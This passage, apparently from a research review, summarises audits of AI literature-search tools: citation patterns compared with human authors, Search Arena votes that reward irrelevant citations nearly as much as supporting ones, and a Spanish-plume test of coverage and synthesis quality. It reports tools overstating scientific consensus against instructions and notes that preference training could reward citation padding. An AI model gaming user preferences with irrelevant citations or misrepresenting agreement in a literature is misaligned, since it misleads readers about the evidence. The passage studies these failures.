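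The models also cited papers that were generally 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those the human authors cited for the same type of citation. The gap was widest for supporting citations and much smaller for contrasting ones, where two of the models cited less-cited papers than the humans had. This comparison covers only references that the researchers could match to a database, which was 82% of DeepSeek's but 40% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

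In these fields, many contrasting citations are to older methods that the new paper claims to beat, so the fall in contrasting citations does not mean that contrary evidence was left out. As in other benchmarks, the models were judged against the citations that the papers' authors chose. Those authors cited themselves or recent co-authors in 7% to 10% of cases where the researchers could trace the connection, compared with under 2% for the models, so the models may have been fairer in this respect.

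### What users reward

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes in which people compared answers from two anonymous AI systems that could search the web. They tended to prefer answers with more citations.

The researchers then checked whether the citations in about 800 conversations supported their claims. They fitted a model that predicts votes from the differences between the two answers. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tend to win. The coefficient was nearly the same for irrelevant citations (0.27) as for citations that supported their claims (0.29), presumably because most users didn't open the links. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect.

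These are correlations, and users also preferred longer answers, which probably have more citations. But if citations do make users more likely to vote for an answer, training a model on such votes will reward it for adding citations, whether or not they are relevant. This need not lead to cherry-picking, since a null study adds as much to the citation count as a positive one. However, it does not specifically reward finding null studies, and irrelevant pages are easier to find than good studies.

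A long list of sources is a poor sign of careful research. In DeepTRACE's audit, You.com's research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left two-thirds of them uncited. Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining users' preferences with objective measures, such as whether citations match their claims. That would discourage irrelevant citations, but not omissions.

### A test against an independent search

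None of the audits described so far used an independent search of the literature. Naser consulted databases only to confirm that papers existed, and *Citing Less Critically* used the authors' own citations. The others relied on the cited pages, users' votes, ordinary search results or other answers from the same product.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* compared AI tools with a complete manual review from 2025 on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe thunderstorms to western Europe. For the manual review, researchers had searched four sources for the exact phrase "Spanish plume" and found 102 articles, 18 of which discussed the plume in substance. This list made it possible to count what the AI tools missed.

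Five tools searched for the same articles in July and August 2026. The best found 42, the worst found only seven, and all five together found 57. Limited access caused much of the problem. When the researchers logged in to a university library, the coding agent Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Some websites had blocked automated access even to free articles.

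Paywalls can distort a review even though they don't select studies by their results. The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards and 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A search like this would favour the newer studies in a field where older and newer studies have conflicting results, as in the pneumococcal vaccine trials that Gøtzsche describes.

In a separate test, the researchers gave three of the tools all 102 articles. The tools identified all 18 substantial articles, but also classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A reader who relied on them would greatly overestimate how much research there is on the plume.

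The same three tools then wrote a synthesis of the articles on ten themes. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which, judged the syntheses largely accurate but saw little insight in them. One expert gave all three tools between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy and between 2.3 and 2.5 for insight, and called one "just a summary without any insights". The other was more generous, especially to Claude, but had led the original review and so may have been too close to the subject. The instructions may have limited the tools, since they penalised unsupported statements and didn't ask for interpretation.

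The researchers ran each tool once, on one topic. They didn't sort the articles by result, so they measured how much of the literature the tools covered, not whether the tools favoured one side.

The experts found that all three tools misrepresented the literature as a whole by overstating how far researchers agree. NotebookLM's synthesis referred to "absolute consensus". The tools had been instructed not to call anything a consensus unless the sources showed it. Better searching would not have prevented this, because the tools had access to every relevant article.

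One synthesis also described the plume as a warm, moist layer of air. By the original definition, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so a checker who compared the sentence with one of them would have marked it as correct.
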